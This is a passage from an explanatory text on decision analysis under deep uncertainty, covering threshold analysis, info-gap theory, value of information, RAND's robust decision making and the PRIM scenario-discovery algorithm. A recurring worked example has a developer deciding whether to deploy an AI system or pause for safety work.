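The first example covers 14 trials of six thrombolytic (clot-dissolving) treatments, numbered 1 to 6. The outcome is the odds of death on a logarithmic scale, where a change of 0.01 changes the odds by about 1%. Treatment 3 came out best. In the only trial that compared treatments 3 and 6, a change of just 0.01 in favour of treatment 6 would make it the recommendation. For seven of the other trials, no plausible bias would be large enough to change the recommendation. A guideline writer therefore doesn't need to examine those seven trials closely.

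Phillippo and colleagues then changed two results at once. Both came from a trial that compared treatments 1, 3 and 4, so a flaw in how it was run could have distorted them together. If only the result comparing treatments 4 and 1 changes, it has to shift by 5.28, nearly a 200-fold change in the odds, to make treatment 5 the best. But if the other result shifts by 0.14 to the disadvantage of treatment 3, a shift of 0.02 to the disadvantage of treatment 4 is enough.

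That contrast is smaller than it looks, because the 0.14 accounts for nearly all of the effect. A shift of 0.12 against treatment 3 would by itself change the recommendation to treatment 4. The extra 0.02 only makes treatment 5 the replacement instead, so the joint analysis here mostly adds information about which treatment would replace treatment 3.

The tiny threshold of 0.01 is also less worrying than it seems, because a wrong choice among treatments 3, 5 and 6 would probably do little harm. There was no good evidence of a difference between them, and Phillippo and colleagues thought a guideline panel would probably recommend any of the three, unless cost or side effects distinguished them.

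Their second example is much larger, with 41 interventions for social anxiety and 100 trials. Group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the antidepressant phenelzine was the best. They analysed the combined evidence for each of 84 treatment comparisons and measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. The smallest change that altered the recommendation was 0.46, and only five thresholds were below 0.8, a common benchmark for a large effect. Crossing any of those five changed the recommendation to cognitive therapy.

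Trials of drugs might all share the same bias, so Phillippo and colleagues also tested a common shift in every comparison between a drug and an inactive control. To find the threshold for a shared bias, you add up the reciprocals of the separate thresholds for a given rival and take the reciprocal of the sum. If a bias of 0.6 in any one of three trials would make that rival the best, a bias of 0.2 shared by all three would do the same, provided its effects are all in the same direction. Effects in opposite directions partly cancel. The shared threshold was 0.67 for the anxiety drugs and 0.66 in the opposite direction for psychological treatments. Phillippo and colleagues thought both were probably much larger than any plausible shared bias.

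The map can't be drawn when more than three results change at once. Phillippo and colleagues suggest reporting the nearest point at which each rival treatment ties with the recommended one, which gives the distance described above. The method can't detect bias, so someone still has to judge how large a bias is plausible. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain*, a network meta-analysis, later used Phillippo's software to run a threshold analysis and cited a recommendation from NICE, which issues health guidelines in England.

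### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which uses a distance of this kind to choose between options when nobody can supply probabilities. The analyst starts with a best estimate of the inputs and draws a series of ever larger ranges around it, indexed by a number α. The decision maker sets the worst result they could accept. The robustness of an option is then

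the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ R_c for every u in U(α),

where R(q, u) is the result of option q when the inputs are u, R_c is the worst acceptable result, and U(α) is the range of size α. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest robustness.

Suppose the range allows p, r and L each to be wrong by up to a fraction α in either direction. If we require pausing to be at least as good as deploying, the worst case is that all three are too high. The robustness of the pause is then the 21% from the start of this section.

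Ben-Haim usually applies the requirement to each option's own result. Suppose the developer can accept an expected loss of at most 6 units, with no background loss and C fixed at 1. For deploying, the worst case at α is 4 × (1 + α)², which reaches 6 when α is about 22%. For pausing, the worst case is 2 × (1 + α)³ + 1, because r can be too high while p and L are too low. This reaches 6 when α is about 36%, so the developer should pause. But a developer who could accept an expected loss of 16 would find deploying slightly more robust, at 100% compared with 96%. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, treats such reversals as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, since the right choice depends on the outcome the person needs.

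The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) proved that info-gap is a special case of the maximin rule, published by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. In an FAQ, Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that the two are closely related but shows that they can lead to different choices from the same information, as they do in the developer's example. If the inputs could be wrong by up to 90%, the worst loss is about 14.4 units from deploying and 14.7 from pausing, so someone who minimises the worst loss should deploy. Someone who needs to keep the loss under 6 units can't be sure of doing so with either option, but pausing tolerates more error before the loss could reach that limit. As far as I can tell from the algebra,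 both men are right, because Sniedovich's proof treats α as part of the decision, while Ben-Haim's comparison fixes it beforehand.

The more serious objection is that info-gap searches only around a best guess, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty, so it may search in the wrong place. Sniedovich also proved that once the full range of possibilities extends a little past the point of failure, its size doesn't affect the robustness of the best option. The developer's 21% would be the same whether p could be as high as 8% or 80%.

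In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the best guess is that the assets will return 16 and 14, the info-gap answer is to put 60% in the first. If the guess is 20 and 20, the answer is to put half in each, and the robustness almost doubles. As the guess moves from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the best share to put in the first asset rises from zero to 100%. The investor therefore can't justify choosing one of these portfolios without a good reason to prefer one guess over the others.

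Ben-Haim replies that the ranges usually grow without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to any one neighbourhood. He concedes that changing the best guess will usually change the decision. But using a guess doesn't mean assuming it is correct, since the purpose is to find out how wrong it can be. The greater the robustness, the wider the area around the guess in which confidence is justified. How much robustness is enough is a matter of judgement.

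I find that reply convincing when the robustness is larger than the disagreement about the inputs, but here it isn't. An error of 21% around p = 4% covers roughly 3.2% to 4.8%. The colleague who puts p at 1% can run the same analysis from that starting point and will find that deploying stays best for errors of up to 26%. So one can report a robust case for pausing and the other an even more robust case for deploying, and comparing the two percentages won't show who is right. Sniedovich advises repeating the analysis from several starting points across the full range, which at least reveals the conflict.

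Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. He cites theorems that support this, but they hold only under particular conditions. The dispute is unresolved. Sniedovich (2012) called it incautious to use this kind of local measure under severe uncertainty, Ben-Haim called the criticism tendentious, and in *Review 2-2022* (2022) Sniedovich was still criticizing Ben-Haim's more recent work.

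### How likely a wrong choice is, and how much it costs

The distance to the boundary doesn't show how likely the inputs are to cross it, or how large the loss would be from being on the wrong side. Anyone willing to put probabilities on the inputs can calculate both. For example, if r, L and C stay at their base values and p is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average p is still 4%, so the developer should pause, for an expected loss of 3 units. There is a 50% chance that pausing is the wrong choice, because if p is 1%, deploying loses 1 unit and pausing loses 1.5.

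Suppose the developer could learn p before choosing. At 1% they would deploy and lose 1 unit, and at 7% they would pause and lose 4.5. The average loss is 2.75, compared with 3 without the information, so learning p is worth 0.25 units. If p is instead either 3% or 5%, the developer would pause in both cases, losing 2.5 or 3.5. The average loss is still 3, so learning p is worth nothing.

This is the same information value that appeared earlier for an evenly spread p. Felli and Hazen define it as the expected result when the decision maker can choose after learning the input, minus the expected result of the best choice made without learning it:

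EVPI(x) = E[max over options of E(V | x)] − max over options of E(V).

Here V is the value of an option, and x is the input or group of inputs that someone might learn. EVPI is the expected value of perfect information about x. (Many writers use "EVPI" only for learning every input at once, and "partial EVPI" for learning some of them.) Felli and Hazen point out that EVPI equals the probability that the decision changes multiplied by the average loss avoided when it does. In the first case, that is 50% × 0.5 = 0.25.

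The chance of a wrong choice can be misleading by itself:

| Possible values of p | Average p | Chance that pausing is wrong | Value of learning p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% or 5%, equally likely | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.9% or 6.1%, equally likely | 4% | 50% | 0.025 |
| 1% or 7%, equally likely | 4% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1% (nine chances in ten) or 20% | 2.9% | 90% | 0.45 |

The second and third rows have the same chance of error, but the resulting loss is ten times as large in the third. The last row is the example from the previous section, where the developer should pause even though the pause will probably prove unnecessary. Felli and Hazen argued in 1998 that measures based only on the likelihood of a changed decision can greatly overstate how sensitive a problem is, because the change in payoff is often small.

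Calculating information value one input at a time can also miss combinations that would change the decision. Suppose p is 2.5% or 5.5% and r is 30% or 70%, all equally likely and independent. Learning p alone is worth nothing because, with r at its average of 50%, the pause prevents at least 1.25 units, which exceeds its cost of 1. Learning r alone is also worth nothing because, with p at its average of 4%, the pause prevents at least 1.2. But if both are low, the pause prevents only 0.75. Someone who learned both would find this a quarter of the time and save 0.25 units by not pausing, so learning both is worth about 0.06.

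The throat-cancer example shows a milder version of this. Learning any single input was worth less than 2.7% of the 108 quality-adjusted weeks. Learning the most valuable pair, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation and the quality of life after it, was worth 3.3%, and learning every uncertain input was worth 5.6%, or about 6 weeks. Felli and Hazen doubted that the problem was sensitive to any one input, but thought it looked sensitive to the inputs as a whole. Their formula works as easily for groups of inputs as for single ones, so it doesn't require a separate measure of distance or a choice of units.

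Research rarely gives perfect information, so *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* separates the value of perfect information, which is the most that any research on an input could be worth, from the expected value of sample information, which is the value of one particular study. With the imperfect safety test from the previous section, the developer in the last row of the table would deploy after a pass and pause after a fail, reducing their expected loss from 2.45 units to about 2.38. The test is therefore worth about 0.07 units, less than a sixth of the 0.45 units for learning p exactly. If running the test would delay deployment by a month, it isn't worth running, because the delay would add about 0.08 units of loss, a twelfth of the 1 unit for a year's delay.

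## Robust decision making: testing a plan against thousands of possible futures

Robust decision making (RDM), a method from RAND, starts from a plan. Analysts use a model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the sets under which it fails, and use them to improve the plan. By contrast, value-of-information analysis needs a probability distribution for the inputs, and info-gap theory needs a best guess.

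### From combat models to exploratory modelling

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of war. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force set sail, and everyone knew which forces would meet. RAND's sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the fighting before it began. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

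In 1993, RAND researcher Steven Bankes distinguished two uses of models. A consolidative model combines the known facts into a stand-in for the real system, and people can use it to predict once they have validated it. People use an exploratory model to work out what follows from many different sets of assumptions, without treating any of them as the right one. The developer can use the deploy-or-pause formula as an exploratory model to find the decision boundary without forecasting p. The formula still has to be roughly right, because running it thousands of times doesn't correct its errors.

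In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners consider hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for robust plans, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Such plans are often adaptive, changing as new information arrives. When they tried this method on global sustainable development, they found no fixed near-term strategy that was robust.

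RDM follows the "agree on decisions" order, in which the plan comes before the forecast, so opponents of the plan have no forecast to attack. In their 2013 summary, Lempert and colleagues gave a typical question: what would people need to believe to choose option B over option A? RDM addresses this question by varying all the inputs at once, whereas a switching value answers it for only one input.

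### Framing the decision and sampling the cases

The parties begin by listing what they can't control, what they can do, how the two produce results, and how they will judge those results. RAND analysts call these exogenous uncertainties, policy levers, relationships and measures, or XLRM for short. For the developer, with L fixed at 100, the list could look like this:

| Part of the frame | Deploy-or-pause example |
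|---|---|
| Uncertainties | p from 0 to 8%, r from 0 to 100%, C from 0.5 to 1.5 units, B from 0 to 50 units |
| Levers | Deploy now, or pause for a year |
| Relationships | Loss from deploying = p × L + B; loss from pausing = p × (1 − r) × L + C + B |
| Measure | Expected loss |

The analyst then needs a set of cases, each with one value for every input. With ten values for each of these four inputs, trying every combination would take 10,000 cases, and a model with thirty inputs would need more cases than any computer could run. Most analysts sample instead, often with Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 cases, the analyst cuts the range of each input into 1,000 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. The analyst then shuffles each input's list of values separately. The first p, r, C and B in the shuffled lists make the first case, the second values make the second case, and so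 on.

Each slice of each input appears exactly once, however many inputs there are. This spreads the cases evenly over each input taken alone, but it can still miss rare combinations. All four inputs fall in their top tenth only once in 10,000 cases on average, so a sample of 1,000 would probably not include such a case.

Next the analyst calculates the result of every plan in every case and marks the cases in which a plan misses its goal or another option would have been better. An algorithm such as PRIM then looks for simple conditions that describe most of the marked cases. The parties use those conditions to revise the plan, and the cycle starts again.

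### Missed goals and regret

How the analyst marks the cases determines what the search can find. The analyst can use a satisficing criterion, which treats any result that meets a set goal as good enough, and mark every case that misses the goal. Suppose the developer's board wants an expected loss of at most 30 units. Pausing misses that goal in 46% of the range of inputs. It always misses when B is above 29.5 and never when B is below 20.5, so a search for the conditions of failure would mostly find high background loss.

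That correctly describes when the pause misses the goal, but it doesn't help the developer choose, because deploying also misses the goal in 99% of those cases.

The other way is to mark cases by regret, which is the gap between the chosen option's result and the best available option's result. The regret from pausing is C − p × r × L when that is positive and zero otherwise, because B cancels out. It is positive in 38% of the range, and these are exactly the cases on the other side of the decision boundary, where the developer should have deployed. Marking by regret therefore finds changes of decision directly, while an analyst who marks missed goals must also check whether another plan would have met the goal.

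The size of the regret matters too. Pausing has an average regret of 0.23 units over the range and a worst regret of 1.5, while deploying has an average of 1.23 and a worst of 7.5. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest worst regret, which here is pausing. RDM analysts more often look for a plan that keeps regret low in most cases, so that one extreme case doesn't determine the choice.

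If every plan on the list ends in disaster, the least bad one still has zero regret. Measuring the plans against a goal is more useful in that case, because the parties can see that every plan misses it and that they need to look for one that isn't on the list. A goal is also the natural measure when a law or contract sets one.

But someone has to choose the goal, and that choice can change which plan meets it more often. With B left out of the example, only the risk and the delay count. If the goal is an expected loss of at most 4 units, pausing meets it in 74% of the range and deploying in 50%. If the goal is at most 1 unit, deploying meets it in 12.5% and pausing in 7%, because the delay alone often causes a loss of 1 unit or more. The two plans tie at a goal of about 1.35 units. Anyone who picks the plan that meets the goal most often should therefore vary the goal as well as the inputs.

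The terrorism insurance study is an example of marking by comparison. RAND's analysts ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 inputs and separated the cases in which renewing the federal guarantee saved taxpayers money from those in which it didn't. Lempert and colleagues reported that two inputs did most to separate the cases: the share of uninsured losses that Congress would compensate, and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 11 September 2001. A plot of those two inputs amounts to a two-way threshold map, except that the computer picked the axes from the 17 inputs.

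### Revising the plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, used a goal instead. The agency had not accounted for climate change in its 2005 plan. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases out to 2030, and the agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

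The analysts varied six inputs and found that costs were high when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of it soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected. Varying one input at a time would have missed this, since none of the three caused high costs alone.

The agency then tested revised plans in the same 200 cases. One took the same first steps as the old plan but reviewed supply and demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large. It failed in about 30 cases. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which failed in 25. Because every plan faced the same cases, the counts can be used to compare the plans. In at least 90 or so cases, the old plan failed and the first revised plan met the goal.

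The developer could revise the pause in a similar way. Pausing fails when the safety work achieves little, so the developer might spend three months finding out r and then deploy if it is below 25%. Suppose those three months cost a quarter of C, reveal r exactly and remove no risk by themselves. The share of cases with a regret above half a unit then drops from 22% to 11%. But the revised plan fails in some new cases. If p is 8%, r is 20% and C is 0.5, the full pause would prevent 1.6 units of loss at a cost of half a unit, but the developer deploys after three months because r is below 25%. The next round would start with cases like this, and the developer might replace the rule about r with one about p × r.

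### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico, and nobody knows how much water it will carry in thirty years. In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates its main dams, began a study with the seven states that share the river. With help from RAND, they used RDM to find out when the system would fail and what they could do about it.

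The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, for a total of 23,508 cases. The flows came from historical records, reconstructions of the ancient climate and climate models. For each case, the analysts simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month to 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

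Under existing management, the lake was vulnerable when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer, the lake was at risk even if precipitation rose by a few per cent.

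The study then tested four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year, a simulated manager checked the reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and added the next most cost-effective measure when the readings fell below set levels. Where supply declined, the broadest portfolio and the one designed for reliability left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, and cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A portfolio that favoured the environment cost $4.75–5.25 billion a year and protected the lake less well. The simulations didn't identify a single best portfolio, because the choice depends on how much reliability is worth.

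The rules for sharing the river's water expire in 2026, and the agency has used the same approach to help choose new ones. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how the agency tested each alternative on 400 sequences of flow, each with three starting reservoir levels, for 1,200 cases in all. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods that includes RDM.) The agency defined robustness as the percentage of cases in which an alternative meets a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, above 3,500 feet in every month to 2060.

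One alternative, Supply Driven, was likely to miss that goal if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. So the alternative would probably fail if those ten years were repeated, which people can understand without a forecast.

This result concerns a missed goal, so it doesn't show that a different alternative would be better. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final impact statement, warns that even unprecedented cuts in deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. In those futures, the drought acts like the background loss B, and the goal may be unachievable under any plan.

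RDM's developers hope that starting from plans instead of forecasts will help people agree. For the Colorado River, the agency gave webinars and built a website where anyone could test a strategy. By November 2025, users had designed 356 strategies of their own, and the site strongly influenced one of the alternatives. Yet after four years of talks, the seven states still had no agreement on long-term rules. The analysis could show them when Lake Powell would run low, but it could not determine which states should give up water. The government proposed a ten-year framework under which it would normally set the rules for two years at a time. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* lists the first set, for 2027 and 2028.

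### Can an analyst do without probabilities?

A Bayesian can object that RDM still relies on probabilities. Counting the cases in which a plan succeeds gives every case the same weight, so the analyst has in effect assumed that each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. The choice of ranges then serves as a forecast that nobody has had to defend.

In the developer's example, deploying is better in 38% of cases when p ranges from 0 to 8%, in 59% when the range stops at 4%, and in 23% when it extends to 16%. Each plan is better in half the cases when the range ends at about 5.2%. If the developer chooses the plan that is better in more cases, the decision could therefore depend on where the analyst ended the range.

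The Bureau of Reclamation says that percentages in ordinary risk analysis can be highly sensitive to the set of flow sequences. It therefore samples a much broader range of sequences and uses the percentages only to rank the alternatives. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* adds that analysts need to select the sequences systematically. These precautions help, but a ranking can also change with the sample, as it does for the developer.

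The conditions under which a plan fails depend less on the sample than the percentages do. The developer's decision boundary is p × r × L = C whatever the ranges. The figure of 11.9 million acre-feet depends partly on the sample, because the agency looked for the flow above which about 90% of cases met the goal. A different mix of cases could shift that flow somewhat.

RDM's defenders have a further reply, which is to bring probabilities in at the end. The analyst first divides the cases into a few scenarios, then works out how likely one of them would have to be for a different plan to become the best. For example, the developer could call p below 2% the low-risk scenario and p from 2% to 8% the high-risk one. Averaged over the sampled cases, pausing loses half a unit compared with deploying in the low-risk scenario and gains 1.5 units in the high-risk one. If q is the probability of the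 high-risk scenario, the plans tie when

1.5 × q = 0.5 × (1 − q),

so q is 25%. Anyone who thinks that the high-risk scenario has more than one chance in four should pause.

Robalino and Lempert used this approach in 2000 to compare a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they ran it in 1,611 cases that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in later emissions. They then mapped which policy was better against the probability of serious climate damage and the probability that market failures would slow the spread of new technology. The tax alone was better when both probabilities were low, and the combination was better over most of the rest of the map. A computer search of the inputs they hadn't examined found no cases that contradicted this conclusion.

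In 2015, the RAND researcher Evan Bloom found that if the most severe decline in the Colorado River's supply had a probability of about 30%, the measures in the 2012 study would probably be insufficient, and the states would need more radical ones, such as water markets or new technology. Water managers can debate whether 30% is too high much more easily than they can debate a probability distribution for every year's flow.

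The reply doesn't completely remove the sampling problem, because each scenario still contains many cases that someone has to average over. The 25% above assumes that p averages 5% in the high-risk scenario. If the plausible values are mostly near the bottom of that scenario and average 2.5%, pausing gains only a quarter of a unit there, and the tie rises to 67%. An analyst can reduce the problem by using narrower scenarios or by reporting the tie under several weightings.

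Adding probabilities last also can't correct ranges that were too narrow at the start. If the developer had sampled p only up to 0.5%, pausing would not have been better in any sampled case, whatever the value of q.

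## How PRIM finds the conditions under which a plan fails

After running a plan through a thousand cases and marking those in which it fails, an analyst needs to describe the failures in a way that people can remember and debate. In robust decision making, analysts usually do this with PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) introduced PRIM as a general method for finding regions of the inputs where an output is much higher than its average, and for describing those regions with simple rules. Medical statisticians, for example, can use it to look for groups of patients with an unusually high risk of death. For scenario discovery, the analyst sets the output to 1 for each case of interest and 0 for every other case, so PRIM searches for regions with a high proportion of cases of interest.

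PRIM describes each region as a box, which is a set of limits on some of the inputs, such as "p below 4% and r below 50%". With two inputs, a box is a rectangle on the threshold map. With nine inputs, nobody can draw it, but it is still a short list of limits. The three conditions that made the Inland Empire agency's water plan too expensive form a box.

### Peeling and pasting

The algorithm goes as follows:

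1. Start with a box that holds every case.
2. For each input, find two thin slices of the box: the cases with the lowest values of that input, and the cases with the highest. Each slice holds the same small fraction of the cases in the box. This is the peeling fraction, α.
3. For each slice, work out what share of the remaining cases would be of interest if that slice were gone. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share.
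4. Repeat, keeping a record of every box along the way, until the box holds only some minimum share of all the cases.
5. Paste: add small slices back at the edges, as long as the share of cases of interest doesn't fall.
6. Choose one box from the sequence.
7. Remove its cases from the data and search again among the rest. Stop when no good box remains.

With nine inputs, PRIM compares 18 slices at each cut. The slices get thinner as the box shrinks, because α is a fraction of the cases still inside it.

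PRIM is called "patient" because it makes small cuts. *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, Duong's manual for a software package, gives defaults taken from Friedman and Fisher: peel 5% of the box at a time, paste back 1%, and stop at 5% of all the cases. At that rate, PRIM makes about 58 cuts before it stops. An algorithm that halved the data each time would reach about 6% in four cuts, and its first cut would discard half the cases before taking the other inputs into account. Friedman and Fisher contrast their method with "greedy" ones for this reason.

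Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*, explain that α should be small enough that one bad cut does little harm, but not so small that the box depends on random variation in the data. Most people choose 5–10%. There is no correct value, so Ott and Hapfelmeier suggest running PRIM with several values and discarding any box that another box beats.

PRIM includes pasting because it chooses each cut without accounting for later ones. Suppose that in the deploy-or-pause example an early cut removes every case with r above 90%, and later cuts bring p down to 1%. Below 1%, deploying is better whatever r is, so the early cut now excludes cases of interest for no benefit. Pasting puts them back. In practice, pasting often makes little difference. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) left it out, as many researchers do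 when they compare versions of PRIM, and found that this made no significant difference to the results.

The rule in step 3 needs a change when some inputs are categories instead of numbers. Removing one category of a yes-or-no input can remove half the cases, which no slice of a numerical input can do. Suppose 330 of 1,000 cases are of interest. Removing a 10% slice would raise the share to 35.5%, while removing one category would raise it to 40% and discard 500 cases. The simple rule prefers the category. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, tested a more lenient rule, also from Friedman and Fisher, that divides the gain by the number of cases removed:

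(share of interest after the cut − share before) ÷ number of cases removed.

By that rule, removing the slice gains 2.5 points for 100 cases and removing the category gains 7 points for 500, so PRIM removes the slice, which gains more per case. On a model of the European energy system with 46 inputs of mixed types and 20,000 cases, PRIM found better boxes overall with the lenient rule. When every input is a continuous number, the slices are all the same size, so both rules pick the same one.

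### Coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts judge a box by two numbers:

coverage = cases of interest inside the box ÷ all cases of interest

density = cases of interest inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box

Machine learning practitioners call coverage "recall" and density "precision". The starting box contains the whole dataset, so its coverage is 100% and its density is the share of all cases that are of interest. Peeling usually raises density but can never raise coverage, because it only removes cases from the box. The analyst can plot density against coverage for every box in the sequence and choose a box from the resulting curve.

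The third criterion is interpretability, or how easily people can understand the box. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, treats interpretability as decreasing with the number of boxes and the number of restricted inputs. Bryant adds that the three criteria usually conflict and that there is no general formula for combining them, so the software should produce many boxes and let a person choose.

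PRIM optimizes only density. The analyst weighs coverage and interpretability when choosing a box from the sequence, so two careful analysts can get different scenarios from the same data.

### Peeling the deploy-or-pause example

Let the plan be to pause, and count a case as of interest if deploying would have been better. L is 100 and C is 1, as before. This time p can be anywhere from 0 to 10% and r anywhere from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely in the sample. Deploying is better when p × r is less than 1%, which happens in 33% of cases. In a sample of 1,000 that is about 330 cases. (The counts below are what an average sample would contain.)

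There are four slices to consider for the first cut, with α at 10%:

| Slice of 100 cases | Cases of interest in the slice | Density of the remaining 900 |
|---|---|---|
| p above 9% | about 11 | 35.5% |
| r above 90% | about 11 | 35.5% |
| p below 1% | 100 | 25.6% |
| r below 10% | 100 | 25.6% |

Removing the top tenth of p raises density from 33.0% to 35.5%, and so does removing the top tenth of r. The effects are equal because the model uses only the product of p and r. If the background loss B were also in the sample, removing either end of its range would leave density at 33.0%, so PRIM would cut B only by chance.

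Suppose PRIM breaks the tie in favour of p, and keeps doing so. The sequence then includes boxes close to these:

| Box | Cases inside | Cases of interest | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 330 | 33% | 100% |
| p below 5% | 500 | 261 | 52% | 79% |
| p below 3% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 64% |
| p below 2% | 200 | 169 | 85% | 51% |
| p below 1% | 100 | 100 | 100% | 30% |

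The last box has a density of 100%, but it leaves out 70% of the cases in which pausing is a mistake. A developer who remembered only "pausing is wrong when p is below 1%" would be unprepared for those failures.

Which row to choose depends on how bad each kind of error is. A small box misses failures, and a large one includes cases in which pausing was right. If the developer minds both errors equally, the box should include every value of p at which more than half the cases are failures. At p = 2%, deploying is better when r is below 50%, which is half of r's range, so the limit should be 2%. If missing a failure is four times as bad as including a case in which pausing was right, the limit should be 5%, where a fifth of the cases are failures. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to these methods, mentions formal scoring of this sort as an option, alongside judging the curve by eye.

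The tie between p and r doesn't go away after the first cut. Take any box in which p runs from 0 to some limit P and r runs from 0 to some limit R. As long as P × R is at least 1%, its density is

0.01 × (1 + ln(P × R ÷ 0.01)) ÷ (P × R),

which depends only on the product of the two limits. Coverage does too. So the box "p below 2%" has exactly the same density and coverage as "p below 4% and r below 50%", or as "r below 20%" with no limit on p. In a real sample, chance would break each tie, and PRIM would probably wander down a path that cuts some of each. Two analysts with different samples could report quite different-looking boxes that are equally good by both numbers. Interpretability is then the only criterion left, and it favours a box with one limit over a box with two.

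### Searching again for a second box

The box "p below 2%" contains 169 of the 330 cases of interest. If the developer chooses it, removing its cases leaves 800, of which 161 are of interest, so the next search starts at a density of 20%.

This time there is no tie. When p is at least 2%, deploying is better only if r is below 50%, so the top slices of r contain no cases of interest and PRIM removes them first. It then keeps cutting r. When the box reaches "r below 20%", it holds 160 of the remaining cases, of which 129 are of interest, a density of 81%. Together the two boxes hold 360 cases, including 298 of the 330 failures, so joint coverage is 90% and joint density is 83%.

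The developer can now describe the failures of pausing as cases where either the risk is below 2% or the pause would remove less than 20% of it. The switching values from the start were 2% for p and 25% for r, but each was calculated with the other input held at its base value. The boxes let both inputs vary, and they come with a count of how often the description is wrong.

The 10% of failures outside both boxes have p between 2% and 5% and r between 20% and 50%. They include the earlier example of p = 3% with r = 30%, where neither input is low enough by itself to trigger a warning.

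The second box also depends on what the software does with the cases in the first. Most versions of PRIM delete them, but the EMA Workbench, an open-source package for exploratory modelling, can instead keep them in the data and mark them as no longer of interest. The box "r below 20%" would then hold 200 cases, only 129 of them still of interest, and its density would drop to 65%. Adding a second limit, "p above 2%", would bring the density back to 81% and keep the two boxes from overlapping, but it would make the description longer.

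### From California water to renewable fuel

In scenario planning, which is much older than PRIM, experts usually pick two or three big uncertainties and write a story for each combination. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen point out that when the uncertainties are chosen first, surprising combinations of the others may never be considered. In scenario discovery, the analyst varies all the uncertain inputs, runs the model, and only then asks which inputs mattered.

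In 2007, David Groves and Robert Lempert published an early application to long-term water planning in California, *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. They ran many simulations and used statistical analysis to find the futures that mattered most to the planners' choices, rather than starting with stories about the state's future. California's planners later adopted the approach. For the state's 2013 water plan, Groves and Evan Bloom found a scenario in which the planned strategy for the Central Valley performed poorly, then used that scenario to test other strategies.

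The standard worked example is from 2010. Lempert and Benjamin Bryant, who had been his doctoral student, published *Thinking Inside the Box*, which set out scenario discovery with PRIM and the checks that go with it. They studied a proposal that the United States should get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and wanted to know when it would be unacceptably expensive. As Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe it, they took an existing model that calculates costs and greenhouse gas emissions, and varied nine inputs with Latin hypercube sampling. Among them were:

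- the supply of low-cost biomass, from 450 to 1,000 million tons;
- the "backstop" price of biomass, from $90 to $200 a ton, which is roughly what more of it costs once the cheap supply runs out;
- the cost of producing biofuel, from $67 to $134 per unit;
- the elasticity of transport demand, from −0.8 to −0.2, meaning that a 1% rise in the price of fuel reduces demand by between 0.8% and 0.2%.

They ended up with 882 cases. In 89 of them, about a tenth, the policy cost too much.

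Bryant shared the data, so other people can repeat the search. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial that does so with α at 10%, the numbers differ slightly from the published ones because the software handles details such as ties differently. The main boxes are these:

| Box | Cases inside | Cases of interest | Density | Coverage | Inputs restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
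| Everything | 882 | 89 | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| Densest box | 45 | 45 | 100% | 51% | 6 |
| Box 21 in the sequence | 87 | 67 | 77% | 75% | 4 |
| Box 21 with one limit dropped | 95 | 68 | 72% | 76% | 3 |

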